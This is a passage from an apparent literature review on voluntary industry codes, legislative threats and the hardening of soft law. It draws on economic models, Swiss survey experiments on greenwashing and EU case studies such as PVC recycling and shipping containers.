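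All four were present when the EU tightened its budget rules after 2009. When the rules softened in 2002–05, the crisis was mild and two large states, France and Germany, opposed strict enforcement. Both cases seem to fit the theory, but migration does not. From 2015 Europe faced a severe migration crisis, many states had broken the existing asylum rules, and the European Commission, France and Germany all wanted countries to share responsibility for refugees. Yet in 2015–17 soft measures outnumbered binding ones for the first time.

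Governments disagreed deeply about who should take the refugees. In 2016 the Commission proposed that a country refusing its share should pay €250,000 per applicant, but it could not build a consensus. This distributive conflict explains the outcome better than the severity of the crisis does. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the EU adopted binding directives in 2013 and 2016 after a milder crisis and despite some German reluctance.

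Saurugger and Terpan conclude that no single factor is sufficient for hardening, that even all four together do not guarantee it, and that a broad consensus among member states is necessary. The consensus condition is probably right but not very informative, because lawmakers usually have to agree before they can pass a law. Consensus helps predict hardening only if researchers can observe it well in advance.

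### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most clearly about uncertainty. Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts that high uncertainty will delay a statute while people learn what works, and Guzman and Meyer's delegation theory also predicts delay. The crisis explanation suggests that uncertainty will hasten a statute, since Saurugger and Terpan count surprise as part of what makes a crisis severe.

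Part of the conflict comes from treating two kinds of doubt as one. Doubt about what the right rule is is a reason to wait, but doubt about whether others will keep their promises is a reason to bind them now. Lawmakers who have both doubts can impose a broad duty and let a regulator work out the details, in which case obligation and delegation increase early and precision increases later.

Poor compliance should hasten hardening if a binding rule would stop the breaches, but loss avoidance favors staying soft if the breaches would continue anyway. Predicting hardening from a count of breaches therefore also requires some evidence of why they occur.

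| Theory | Who wants hardening | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs and learning (Abbott and Snidal) | Parties that lose when others cheat | Uncertainty falls or opportunism becomes costly | A code hardens while the facts are disputed and cheating is rare |
| Coordination (Guzman and Meyer) | Parties that fear others will deviate | The rule stops being self-enforcing | A rule hardens although nobody expects to gain by breaking it |
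| Loss avoidance (Guzman and Meyer) | Parties that expect binding force to deter breaches | The breaches it would prevent outweigh the added cost of the rest | Parties harden a rule they expect others to go on breaking |
| Delegation theory (Guzman and Meyer) | Parties that cannot lead changes themselves | Conditions settle, renegotiation becomes easier or rival leaders appear | A rule hardens while conditions are changing fast and one leader is accepted |
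| International common law (Guzman and Meyer) | States that wanted a more demanding rule | A tribunal can interpret a vague binding rule | States outside the case ignore its rulings |
| Distributive conflict (Shaffer and Pollack) | Powerful states that benefit from a common rule | Powerful states agree on its terms | A soft norm gains real force while powerful states remain divided |
| EU continuum (Saurugger and Terpan) | EU institutions and large member states | Crisis, poor implementation and political pressure coincide with broad consensus | Norms harden just as often when these conditions are absent |

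## Models of legislative threat

A legislative threat is a signal from lawmakers or officials that a statute will follow unless firms change their conduct. Economists who study pollution have built formal models of how a firm should respond to such a threat. These models start with a company comparing two costs, whereas most theories of why soft law exists start with governments choosing a form of agreement.

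### The threat inequality

Let V be the cost to a firm of a voluntary measure, L its cost under a statute, and p the chance of that statute if the firm refuses. Refusing costs the firm p × L on average, so it accepts the measure if

V ≤ p × L

Suppose the statute would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The firm will accept a code that costs up to 40 but reject one that costs 50, even though the statute would cost twice as much.

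A harsher law that is less likely to pass is an equally effective threat if its expected cost is the same. A 10% chance of a law costing 400, for example, has an expected cost of 40, so it also supports a code costing 40. But harsher bills attract more opposition. In their 2003 model, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell therefore assumed that p, the probability of passage, falls as the proposed law becomes stricter.

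The inequality describes a firm that has not yet acted. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, generalize it to a firm that has already taken some action and will keep paying for it if no statute passes. They also count only costs beyond the point where environmental measures pay for themselves. A code that requires nothing beyond that point therefore has a V of zero, and firms will sign it without any threat.

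### Keeping a code after signing it

A firm makes the same comparison each time it has to pay for the next step. If political attention fades after the signing and p falls from 0.4 to 0.1, only measures costing up to 10 are still worth keeping. A firm could therefore sign a code costing 30 in good faith and later find it cheaper to drop. Money already spent does not affect the comparison, so when attention fades, firms should be more likely to keep one-off investments such as new equipment than measures with recurring costs such as annual audits.

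One reason p falls is that lawmakers may not notice a breach. Suppose they would still pass the law 40% of the time if they knew firms had broken the code, but they find out only 25% of the time. Then p is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. Published measurements of each firm's performance make lawmakers more likely to find out.

Passing a law in advance that takes effect only if firms miss a voluntary target by a set date raises the chance that the law follows a known breach, because lawmakers don't have to assemble a new majority after the breach. They could still repeal or delay the law, so the invented figures below use a 90% chance rather than 100%.

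| Arrangement | Chance that lawmakers learn of a breach | Chance that the law then follows | p | Most costly measure that firms keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 40% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Conditional statute only | 25% | 90% | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| Published measurement only | 90% | 40% | 0.36 | 36 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 81 |

The two devices strengthen each other. A conditional statute is weak without good measurement because it cannot take effect until someone establishes that firms missed the target.

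Delay also weakens the threat. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a regulator that can punish a broken promise only by seeking a law in a later period, and a firm that gives later costs less weight. If the law would cost the firm 100 later and the firm counts that as 80 today, it keeps only promises that cost up to 80, even when the law is certain to follow a breach.

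The firm in this model will sign any agreement, however demanding, because signing postpones legislation. It will then break the agreements that cost too much to keep. If real firms reason the same way, a long list of signatories is poor evidence that they intend to comply.

### Bargaining over the level of the code

In the models so far, the firm can only accept or reject a fixed code. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) instead models a regulator and a firm that negotiate how much pollution the firm will cut, with p fixed from outside. Their working paper on the same problem, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both. A more probable law generally leads to a stricter agreement. If p is high enough, the agreement may reach the level best for society, but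 it may also fall short.

A numerical example shows why there is room to bargain. Suppose a law would require a firm to cut 100 units of pollution. Each unit cut brings the public a benefit of 2. The firm's cost rises with the square of the cut, so 100 units cost 100 but 50 units cost only 25. The law's net benefit is 200 − 100 = 100. If the probability p that the law passes is 0.4, the regulator can expect a net benefit of 40 from trying to legislate. A guaranteed cut of about 23 units would give the same net benefit. The firm would agree to cut up to about 63 units, which would cost it 40, the same as its expected cost if the regulator tried to legislate. Both sides therefore prefer any target between 23 and 63 units to an attempt at legislation, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power.

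If p rises to 0.8, the range shifts up to 55–89 units. A firm would accept the full 100 only if an agreement's flexibility made the cut cheaper than under the statute. At p = 0.8, meeting the target voluntarily would have to cost 80 or less.

This assumes that the regulator represents the public interest. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997), however, finds that agreements which raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare "cannot be ruled out". A regulator biased towards the industry may readily accept a weak code, in which case the agreement between them does not show that the code benefits anyone else.

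### What makes a threat believable

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck 2006) models threats against many kinds of organizations, including banks, universities and professions. In this theory, a threat changes conduct only if firms believe that the lawmaker means it and that enactment is probable enough to be worth avoiding. Both beliefs affect p. If firms see an 80% chance that a senator will pursue a bill and a 50% chance that it will then pass, p is 0.4. p can be low because firms doubt the senator's sincerity or because they doubt the bill has the votes.

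Lawmakers can make a threat more credible by committing themselves in advance or by building a reputation for carrying out threats. Halfteck also lists emotion as a source of credibility, presumably because an angry legislator may carry out a threat even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. The relevant p is always the firms' own estimate, so a threat that lawmakers fully intend to carry out has no effect on a firm that thinks they are bluffing.

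Halfteck objects that a legislator who gets her way by threat needs no majority, faces no presidential veto and leaves no statute for judges to review. He concludes that the long-term damage to democratic government outweighs the benefits. He instead proposes temporary legislation whose implementation is deferred and depends on outcomes, which is close to a conditional statute. This would keep much of the incentive a threat creates while requiring the legislature to vote openly.

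Every threat also implies a promise that firms which comply will be left alone. If firms expect a 15% chance of a statute even when they comply, the code lowers their risk only from 40% to 15%. The most they will pay for it is then 25% of what the statute would cost them, assuming that money spent on the code doesn't make the later statute any cheaper. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017) treats the regulator's ability to commit credibly as a key reason why countries differ in their use of such agreements. The Netherlands has implemented more than 100, while the United States has had difficulty with them. A legislature with many independent actors may therefore struggle to make either the threat or the promise credible, since no one can guarantee that a law will pass or that it won't.

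### Lobbying and the strength of the threat

Both the regulator and the firm can influence the chance of a law, p. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator raises p by working to persuade the legislature, for example by producing evidence that the pollution needs regulating. The firm can weaken the regulator's motive to do this by acting early and alone. In the example above, a voluntary cut of 29 units would cost the firm about 9 and give the public half of the law's net benefit. If the regulator's effort falls in proportion, p drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The most the firm would spend in total under an agreement then falls from 40 to about 27.

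Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action by the firm reduces social welfare when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, because the firm has undermined the threat behind the negotiation, but improves welfare when legislation is the regulator's only option. They obtain similar results in a variant where the firm lobbies directly against the regulator over p.

In Glachant's own model, lobbying lowers L but doesn't change p. The legislature always passes a law if the regulator asks for one, but the firm's campaign contributions weaken the law's content. Lobbying also costs money, which the firm saves by signing an agreement.

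Suppose costs and benefits are the same as before, and a legislator gives campaign contributions and public welfare equal weight. The formulas in Glachant then imply that lobbying lowers the law's requirement from 100 units to 50. The firm would spend 25 on complying and another 25 on lobbying. To avoid both costs, it would agree to a voluntary cut of up to 71 units, well above the 50 the law would require.

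But this holds only if the firm keeps the agreement. A firm that weights next period's costs at 80% of current costs would keep an agreement of up to 63 units, which is still better than the law. A firm that weights them at 40% would keep an agreement of no more than 45 units, so the regulator would do better to legislate. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, concludes that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The case for a voluntary code therefore depends partly on how bad the alternative law would be.

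### Free riding within an industry

Threats usually apply to a whole industry, so a firm that stays out of the code still benefits if the others satisfy lawmakers. Each firm's incentive to join therefore depends on how much its own refusal raises the chance of a law. If one firm's refusal raises that chance only from 38% to 40%, and the law would cost the firm 100, it has reason to spend up to 2 on joining the code, not the law's full expected cost of 40.

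*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) works through an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms miss that target, both will pay a tax of $4 on every unit they emit. Firms that join the voluntary scheme share whatever reduction is needed. The table gives the profits in dollars, with firm A's first.

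| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm A stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both firms have joined, either can raise its profit from 96 to 100 by leaving, because the other will make the whole reduction. The remaining firm then earns 84, which is still more than the 64 it would earn under the tax. In the stable outcome, therefore, one firm meets the target alone. With a stricter target of 12 units, the firm that joins earns only 36, the same as under the tax, so it is also stable for neither to join.

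In Dawson and Segerson's general model, part of an industry joins and the industry still meets its target, though at a higher total abatement cost than under the tax. By contrast, Segerson and Miceli's 1997 paper finds that free riding can make an agreement less likely. The two-firm example works because, once one firm stays out, the other knows that the scheme will fail unless it joins. In an industry with hundreds of firms, few can be so sure that the scheme depends on them.

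Free riding can also lead a participant to support hard law. Dawson and Segerson consider only a tax, which the participating firm wants to avoid. But if a statute limited each firm to 8 units and charged no tax, both firms would earn 96. The firm that had been meeting the target alone would gain 12 because the statute would also bind its competitor.

### Acting before anyone demands a law

Firms may also regulate themselves before anyone proposes a bill. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because organizing politically is costly for consumers, a company can discourage them from seeking a law by voluntarily providing some of what they want. The remaining gain from a law may then be too small to justify a campaign.

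In Lyon and Maxwell's simple model (*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, 2004), an environmental group campaigns for a law only if the improvement it expects from the law is worth more than the campaign costs. The industry can either abate enough in advance to remove that incentive or do nothing and risk the law being passed. The figures below apply their formulas to a law requiring 100 units of abatement at a cost of 100, where 50 units again cost 25. The campaign's cost to the group equals the value it places on 10 units of abatement.

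| Chance that the law passes if the group campaigns | Abatement needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that abatement | Expected cost of facing a campaign | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nothing, and no campaign follows |
| 15% | 33 | 11 | 15 | Acts early |
| 40% | 75 | 56 | 40 | Nothing, and a campaign follows |
| 80% | 87.5 | 77 | 80 | Acts early |

When the chance of a law is 15%, the industry can satisfy the group cheaply. At 80% the group demands a lot, but the law is so likely that the industry may as well meet its demands. At 40%, satisfying the group costs the industry more than risking a law. The threat inequality still holds in this case, and the industry would accept a code costing 40, but nobody offers one that cheap. A stronger threat can therefore lead to less voluntary action, contrary to the common advice that voluntary schemes need the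 strongest possible threat behind them.

Industries also have to guess how much a campaign would cost their opponents. An industry may find it cheapest to do enough to deter an average group and accept the risk that a better-organized one will campaign anyway. But uncertainty can also make firms do more than they would if they knew the group's costs. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as an explanation for why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 even though the federal government opposed mandatory limits.

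### When a threat ends in a statute

In the simplest models, with one firm, full information and promises that everyone keeps, a threat of legislation never leads to a statute because the two sides always find an agreement they both prefer. Legislatures do sometimes pass laws on subjects a voluntary code already covers, so in those cases at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

Firms may have underestimated the threat. If they put the chance of a law at 10% when it is really 40%, they will offer a code costing them no more than 10, and lawmakers may reject it as inadequate. Firms may instead have signed a serious code and then abandoned it because attention faded, the punishment was distant or too many competitors stayed out. Everyone may also have judged the odds correctly, but lawmakers wanted more than firms would offer, as in the 40% row of the last table.

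Because a threat that works leaves no statute, a count of laws may not distinguish weak threats from strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of industries refuse to act when p is 0.1, 60% refuse when it is 0.4, and 10% refuse when it is 0.9. Statutes then follow in 9%, 24% and 9% of cases. The weakest and strongest threats produce equally few laws, even though the weakest changes conduct in only 10% of industries and the strongest in 90%. Laws are most common after the middle threat because most industries still refuse and the legislature acts fairly often when they do.

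Some codes stay voluntary only because no law was likely. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that when political opposition makes a tax impossible, governments may use public voluntary schemes as weak substitutes, offering firms publicity and modest technical help. To distinguish such a scheme from one that satisfied lawmakers, a researcher has to find out whether it led firms to spend money they would not otherwise have spent.

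Each route to a statute should leave different evidence. If firms did not believe the threat of legislation, they should have adopted either no code before the law passed or one that required very little of them. If they broke their promises, monitoring reports from before lawmakers acted should show the shortfall. If lawmakers wanted more than firms would offer, the statute should contain duties that were never in the code, and it may have passed even though firms were complying fully with the code.

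## Experiments and statistical studies of voluntary action and demand for law

If voluntary action can forestall a statute, people who learn that firms are restraining themselves should want less regulation, and firms that face a greater threat of regulation should restrain themselves more. Researchers have tested the first prediction with survey experiments and the second with statistics on pollution.

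A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to groups, gives each group different information and then asks everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the information. Simple comparisons between industries can't isolate the effect of a code in this way, because industries often adopt codes when they are already under pressure. Support for regulating them may then be high despite the code, and the code may even appear to have caused it.

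### How much voluntary action reduces support for regulation

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how firms' voluntary environmental programs affect demand for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

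Malhotra and colleagues found the effect among activists and officials as well as voters. The results for activists and officials matter more to the theory, because in the models of early voluntary action, a firm avoids a law by removing an organized group's reason to campaign for it. Voters who lose interest in a bill may make little difference if activists keep campaigning and officials keep drafting.

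The importance of full participation also affects the incentive to free ride. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, separates the depth of voluntary action (how much firms commit to) from its breadth (how far they act together). A broad but shallow program is the cheapest option for an industry, since it protects every member from political pressure and no firm bears costs that its competitors avoid. But if breadth itself affects public opinion, a single large holdout can increase demand for regulation by more than its share of the pollution would suggest. Each firm then has a stronger reason to join, because its refusal would do more to raise the chance of a law.

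Swiss research suggests that the credibility of voluntary initiatives matters too. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. Switzerland was then debating the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposed constitutional amendment whose supporters wanted a strict and binding version of the United Nations principles on business and human rights (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*). About 60% of participants supported state intervention at the outset. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

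A modest promise can still be credible. A retailer that promises to cut its packaging by 5% and publishes the figures may be easier to believe than one that promises to eliminate packaging and publishes nothing. But the American and Swiss findings differ somewhat on how much voluntary action is needed. NRP 73's *The attitude of the Swiss population to the issue of corporate responsibility* (2019), a research program's summary of a November 2018 survey, concludes that "substantial" voluntary action can partly replace legislation in the public's eyes, while Malhotra and colleagues found that modest action was enough. One possible reason is that the Swiss survey asked about companies' conduct abroad, which voters can rarely observe for themselves.

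Kolcava uses a simple framework, developed with Rudolph and Bernauer, to explain why voluntary action should reduce demand for law:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

R is public demand for an additional unit of government policy, and L is the level of voluntary action that people perceive. P is how much they think more policy would help the environment, and M is how much they think further action would cost firms. As L rises, P falls and M rises, and both changes reduce R. For example, if retailers had already replaced all the packaging that was cheap to replace, a law would have less left to achieve, and each further improvement would cost more.

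L depends on whether people think the measures work and whether they believe the firms' promises. Most people cannot check a company's environmental record, so Kolcava expects them to use a shortcut and find its promises more believable when they think protecting the environment is also good for its profits.

### Stated support and the Swiss referendum

The Responsible Business Initiative went to a referendum on 29 November 2020. According to LexBlog, it won 50.7% of the popular vote but carried only 8.5 of the 12 cantonal majorities it needed (some cantons count as half). It therefore failed, and a counter-proposal that Parliament had adopted was due to take effect automatically in 2021.

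The popular vote was closer than the early surveys might have suggested. In the 2018 survey, support dropped after respondents read arguments against the initiative, so the researchers expected a closer result. An experiment that measures opinion before a campaign may therefore overstate a law's support at the time of the vote. After the referendum, the polling institute gfs.bern surveyed 3,054 eligible voters and found that support from the political center, younger people and women had helped the initiative win its majority.

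The Swiss initiative failed despite winning a majority of the popular vote. Public opinion should matter more in a Swiss referendum than in most lawmaking, because voters decide the question themselves. But a one-point fall in support would have removed the initiative's popular majority without changing the legal result. Researchers therefore cannot convert a fall in stated support directly into a fall in the probability of a statute.

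### Whether the effect survives an accusation of greenwashing

Voluntary action might lose its effect on opinion if people came to see it as hollow. Kolcava tested this in November and December 2019 with 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age. Half the experiment concerned disposable plastic in shops, and half concerned car importers' efforts to sell more electric vehicles. All respondents first read an introduction to the issue, which mentioned that extensive government measures could be costly to consumers.

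Participants were then randomly assigned to groups that read different texts. A placebo group read a neutral description of a procedure in the Swiss parliament. Another group read about the industry's voluntary measures. In the plastics version, retailers promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, or almost 5% of the plastic waste of all Swiss households. A third group read the same text followed by a mock magazine article accusing the industry of greenwashing, or exaggerating how environmentally friendly it is. The article on retailers argued that paper packaging was no better for the environment than plastic and that shops were selling customers "a clear conscience".

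To make sure people read the texts, Kolcava hid the next-page button for 15 or 20 seconds and asked a comprehension question. Respondents then rated their agreement with several statements on seven-point scales. The table shows the effect of reading the accusation.

| What respondents rated | Comparison group | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary measures substantially reduce the harm | Placebo | −0.68 |
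| Protecting the environment is not in the firms' economic interest | Placebo | +0.48 |
| A law should require firms to report on their measures | Voluntary measures only | +0.16 |
| A law should drastically reduce use of the products | Either group | No significant change |

The accusation clearly damaged people's view of the industry, which fell by 0.68 points, or about 41% of a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely answers vary). Support for regulation barely changed. Support for mandatory reporting rose by 0.16 points, which is statistically significant only at the weak 10% level, and it was not significantly higher than in the placebo group.

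However, the experiment doesn't rule out a somewhat larger effect. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to a third of a point. Among respondents who read about cars, the accusation raised support for reporting by 0.27 points compared with the voluntary measures alone, a difference significant at the 5% level.

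Kolcava offers several reasons why beliefs changed more than policy preferences. Support for restricting disposable plastic was already high, so it had little room to rise. Respondents who read the accusation against retailers also placed 0.42 points more responsibility on consumers, and people who plan to change their own shopping may feel less need for a law. Many respondents may already have had firm opinions. Before the experiment, 88% of the sample had named plastic waste or car emissions among the top three environmental issues in Swiss politics.

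The effects also differed by political views. Respondents on the left and those most concerned about the environment became less supportive of regulation after reading about voluntary measures, and the accusation did not raise their support above the placebo group's level. Respondents on the right started with less support for regulation and tended to become more supportive after the accusation. These comparisons are less reliable than the main ones because Kolcava could randomize what people read but not their politics.

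It is also hard to judge from this experiment whether forestalling lasts, because an accusation can only reverse an effect that exists, and the voluntary measures may have had little effect on average. In the car group, the accusation raised support for reporting by 0.24 points compared with the placebo and by 0.27 compared with the voluntary measures alone, so reading about those measures had reduced support by only about 0.03 points. The left-leaning and environmentally concerned respondents provide a better test because the measures did reduce their support.

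An accusation of greenwashing is also weaker than proof of a broken promise, which would show that the firms had failed by their own standard. The mock article about retailers said their plans made no ecological sense, not that they had missed their target, which was still a year away. The source might matter too. Kolcava points out that people who distrust the mainstream media may dismiss an accusation in a magazine. Some of them might take an official monitoring report more seriously.

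A documented breach of a voluntary code would probably restore much of the public support for regulation that the code had reduced, because the Swiss referendum experiment found that only credible initiatives reduced that support substantially. But Kolcava's results give little reason to expect support to rise far above its level before the firms made their promises. If so, a firm that breaks its code loses the protection it had gained but still benefits from the time before the breach was discovered.

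None of these experiments covered AI companies. Kolcava suggests that opinions may be harder to change in sectors that people know well or that politicians discuss often. The effect could therefore differ considerably in size for a newer industry like AI, and it could shrink as AI becomes a regular subject of political debate.

### Public support for a conditional law

People may also want a voluntary scheme and a threat of legislation at the same time. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, studied this with 1,941 Swiss citizens. Each respondent saw five pairs of policy proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals concerned either pesticides or reducing the carbon emissions that the financial sector supports. Each had four features, combined at random.

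This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of one feature while the others vary. Suppose respondents choose 56% of the proposals that provide for monitoring and 44% of those that don't. Since the other features are equally common in both sets, monitoring accounts for the 12-point difference.

Support was higher when a proposal included transparency, monitoring and new legislation if the voluntary measures failed. It was also higher when groups outside government took part in the decision. The results were similar for pesticides and finance. In the models, threats are strongest when published measurement is combined with a conditional statute, and the public seems to favor much the same combination.

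However, respondents held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when outside groups had helped to design it. This could make joint codes attractive to politicians for the wrong reason, since they would take less of the blame if the code failed.

Kolcava's later study of greenwashing leads to a compatible recommendation. Because public opinion shifts so little in the short run, Kolcava advises public authorities to set targets and back them with enforceable provisions in case voluntary measures fail. Kolcava also stresses the value of organized petitions and campaigns. A small group that keeps pressing for a law may matter more than a slight shift in opinion among millions of people who take no action.

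### The threat of regulation and toxic releases

Survey experiments don't show how firms themselves behave. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their 2000 model of early voluntary action with data on toxic chemical releases across US states. They could not observe how likely companies thought a new law was, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in. Consumers should find it easier to organize and demand regulation where more people belong to such groups. They found that firms reduced their toxic releases as membership increased, as the model predicts.

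The result's strength is that it concerns actual pollution. Its main weakness is that conservation group membership was not randomly assigned across states and may reflect much more than the threat of a law. For example, a chemical spill could lead local people to join a conservation group and plant managers to repair their equipment. Membership would rise and releases would fall even if the managers had never thought about legislation. States with many members may also have more customers who prefer clean companies, or stricter enforcement of existing laws.

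Enforcement is an especially plausible alternative explanation. Over 1,200 firms joined the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 program, pledging to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Firms were more likely to join in states with larger environmentalist constituencies, as the threat theory predicts. But there is also evidence that regulators scrutinized participants less and that firms joined partly because they expected this. Firms may cut pollution in the same places and by the same amount whether they want fewer inspections under an existing law or want to prevent a new one.

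Researchers could separate these motives better by following similar plants in two states when only one state's legislature introduces a bill. If releases fell only in that state, and enforcement stayed the same in both, the threat of a statute would be the more likely explanation. Because legislatures do not introduce bills at random, the researchers would also need to check that releases in the two states had moved in parallel before the bill was introduced.

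Even a convincing result of this kind would not show whether cleaner firms face fewer new laws. Kolcava distinguishes two steps, a change in what citizens want and then a change in policy, and tests only the first. Maxwell and colleagues' pollution data come from an earlier stage, when firms decide how to respond to a threat. To show that voluntary action prevented a statute, researchers would need to find bills that lawmakers were ready to pass but dropped because firms had acted.

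## Case studies of the shadow of hierarchy

Several case researchers in Europe have tested the claim that industries regulate themselves, and do it properly, only when the government might otherwise step in. Pollution statistics rarely show whether firms acted because they feared a law, so case researchers try to find out by tracing how an agreement came about and interviewing people who were involved.

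*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) sets out the terms of the debate. It defines "hierarchy" as the legislative and executive decisions through which a democratic government steers. Industries and other specialized groups also make policy outside the legislature, and they do so in the shadow of hierarchy when the government could legislate or issue orders instead. A government can use inducements as well as threats. The paper treats a threat as a matter of probability, as in the threat inequality.

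They also borrow from principal–agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task (the principal) can control whoever carries it out (the agent). A government may let an industry write its own recycling rules because the industry knows more about the technology, but the industry may then do too little. The theory predicts that the industry will do more if the government uses more instruments of control, such as monitoring and the threat of new legislation, and less if the technology is hard for officials to follow or if several principals want different things.

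Héritier and Lehmkuhl judge a group's performance by its decisions and its first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. Their definition excludes long-term changes in behavior, so a code can perform well by this standard before anyone knows whether it has solved the problem.

### Recycling plastic and paper

In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in the PVC and paper industries. They examined each industry at EU level, in Germany and in the United Kingdom, for a total of six cases, and conducted 46 interviews. They tested six hypotheses about why such agreements arise and how well they work. One was that an industry will regulate itself when the government takes first steps towards a new or stricter law. Another was that tighter public control makes the resulting scheme work better.

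A legislative threat preceded most of the agreements. British PVC was the exception, so something else must have led that industry to act. The EU paper case is weaker evidence that threats lead to agreements, because the EU's threat to tighten existing legislation on the industry never became concrete. Paper companies may still have worried about stricter rules, but such a vague threat is unlikely to have influenced them much.

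The paper industry met its recycling target of 56%. PVC companies had a target of recycling 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010. They recycled 38,800 tonnes in 2005 and 83,000 in 2006, about 42% of the target with four years left. Public control was weak in both industries, and Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives. Recycling paper paid for itself, so companies had a reason to do it even if no one monitored them.

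The conclusion about PVC is provisional because the figures stop well before the deadline. The tonnage recycled more than doubled in one year, and two more years of doubling would have taken it past the target. Because control was weak in both industries, comparing them can show that firms may keep a promise without strict control if doing so is profitable, but it can't show that strict control would have raised PVC recycling. The degree of control is also uncertain, since Héritier and Eckert call the shadow over implementation weak, while Héritier and Lehmkuhl, summarizing the same study, at one point call it absent.

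One reason companies could doubt the threat of legislation was that the European Commission was divided. Its environment department would have preferred legislation, while its enterprise department considered self-regulation desirable. The Commission normally has to propose EU legislation before anyone can vote on it, so industry had an ally inside the institution that would have drafted the bill. Companies could reasonably conclude that a law was less likely than the environment department's statements suggested. The PVC industry still made commitments, but the disagreement gave companies less reason to fear the consequences of missing them.

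Héritier and Eckert are less clear about the role of campaign groups. Their earlier working paper, *New modes of governance in the shadow of hierarchy* (2007), contradicts itself on whether watchdog campaigns mattered. The published article's abstract mentions only the threat of legislation as the reason industries were willing to act. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's summary of the published study reports that campaign pressure was important only for PVC, and that carrying out an agreement requires at least a weak shadow of hierarchy "rather than merely monitoring by NGOs".

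Those two findings are compatible if campaigners can push an industry into making a promise but cannot make it keep that promise. Campaigners may be more useful where a voluntary scheme gives them a formal role. For example, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* describes how civil society organizations collected data for the monitoring exercise under the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech.

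Two other studies in Héritier and Lehmkuhl's collection suggest that a threat's effect depends on the kind of decision at stake and on whether the government can carry out the threat without damaging something it wants to keep. Burkard Eberlein studied the Florence Energy Forum, in which regulators and companies worked on rules for Europe's energy market. The Commission maintained the threat of legislation throughout to break deadlocks, and the forum produced workable technical guidelines, but it did less well when a decision created winners and losers. Stijn Smismans studied the European social dialogue, in which employers and trade unions negotiate agreements on working life. The Commission and national ministers could refuse to endorse an agreement, but this power had little practical effect because using it would have damaged the credibility of the whole dialogue.

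### A threat that broke up an agreement

In *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Meyer (2012) describes a case involving shipping containers in which a credible threat seems to have destroyed a voluntary agreement. The standard international container wastes space when loaded with the pallets that European warehouses use, so carriers within Europe developed their own. Road haulers wanted light containers, while shipping companies wanted ones they could stack. Many of the resulting containers were incompatible, and moving goods from a truck to a train or barge often meant repacking them.

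In the mid-1990s, companies that specialized in combining road and rail transport began work on a common container design in a technical committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), a private standards body. In May 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a long container and a short one. The new design could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the equivalent international container, and could be lifted by crane and stacked.

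The Commission tried to help in 2003 by proposing to recognize the design as an official European standard. Companies could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted that it might later make the design compulsory. In a consultation paper it had predicted that older containers would disappear within five to fifteen years, without specifying whether legislation or the market would remove them. It then avoided questions about its plans, and rumors spread that it would allow tax breaks for the new design, make some EU transport funding conditional on using it, or ban other containers after a transition period.

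The industry took the threat seriously. The Commission's transport department had broad powers in the field and a reputation for imposing legislation on companies. Under the shadow-of-hierarchy theory, the companies should have finished the standard quickly.

Instead, carriers that had ignored the committee joined it to change the design or block it. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels could carry only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, which cut their capacity by a quarter. A sea carrier's representative argued that thinner walls would let one container fit both ships and pallets, which the committee had claimed was impossible. The design lost its majority, and CEN never called a vote.

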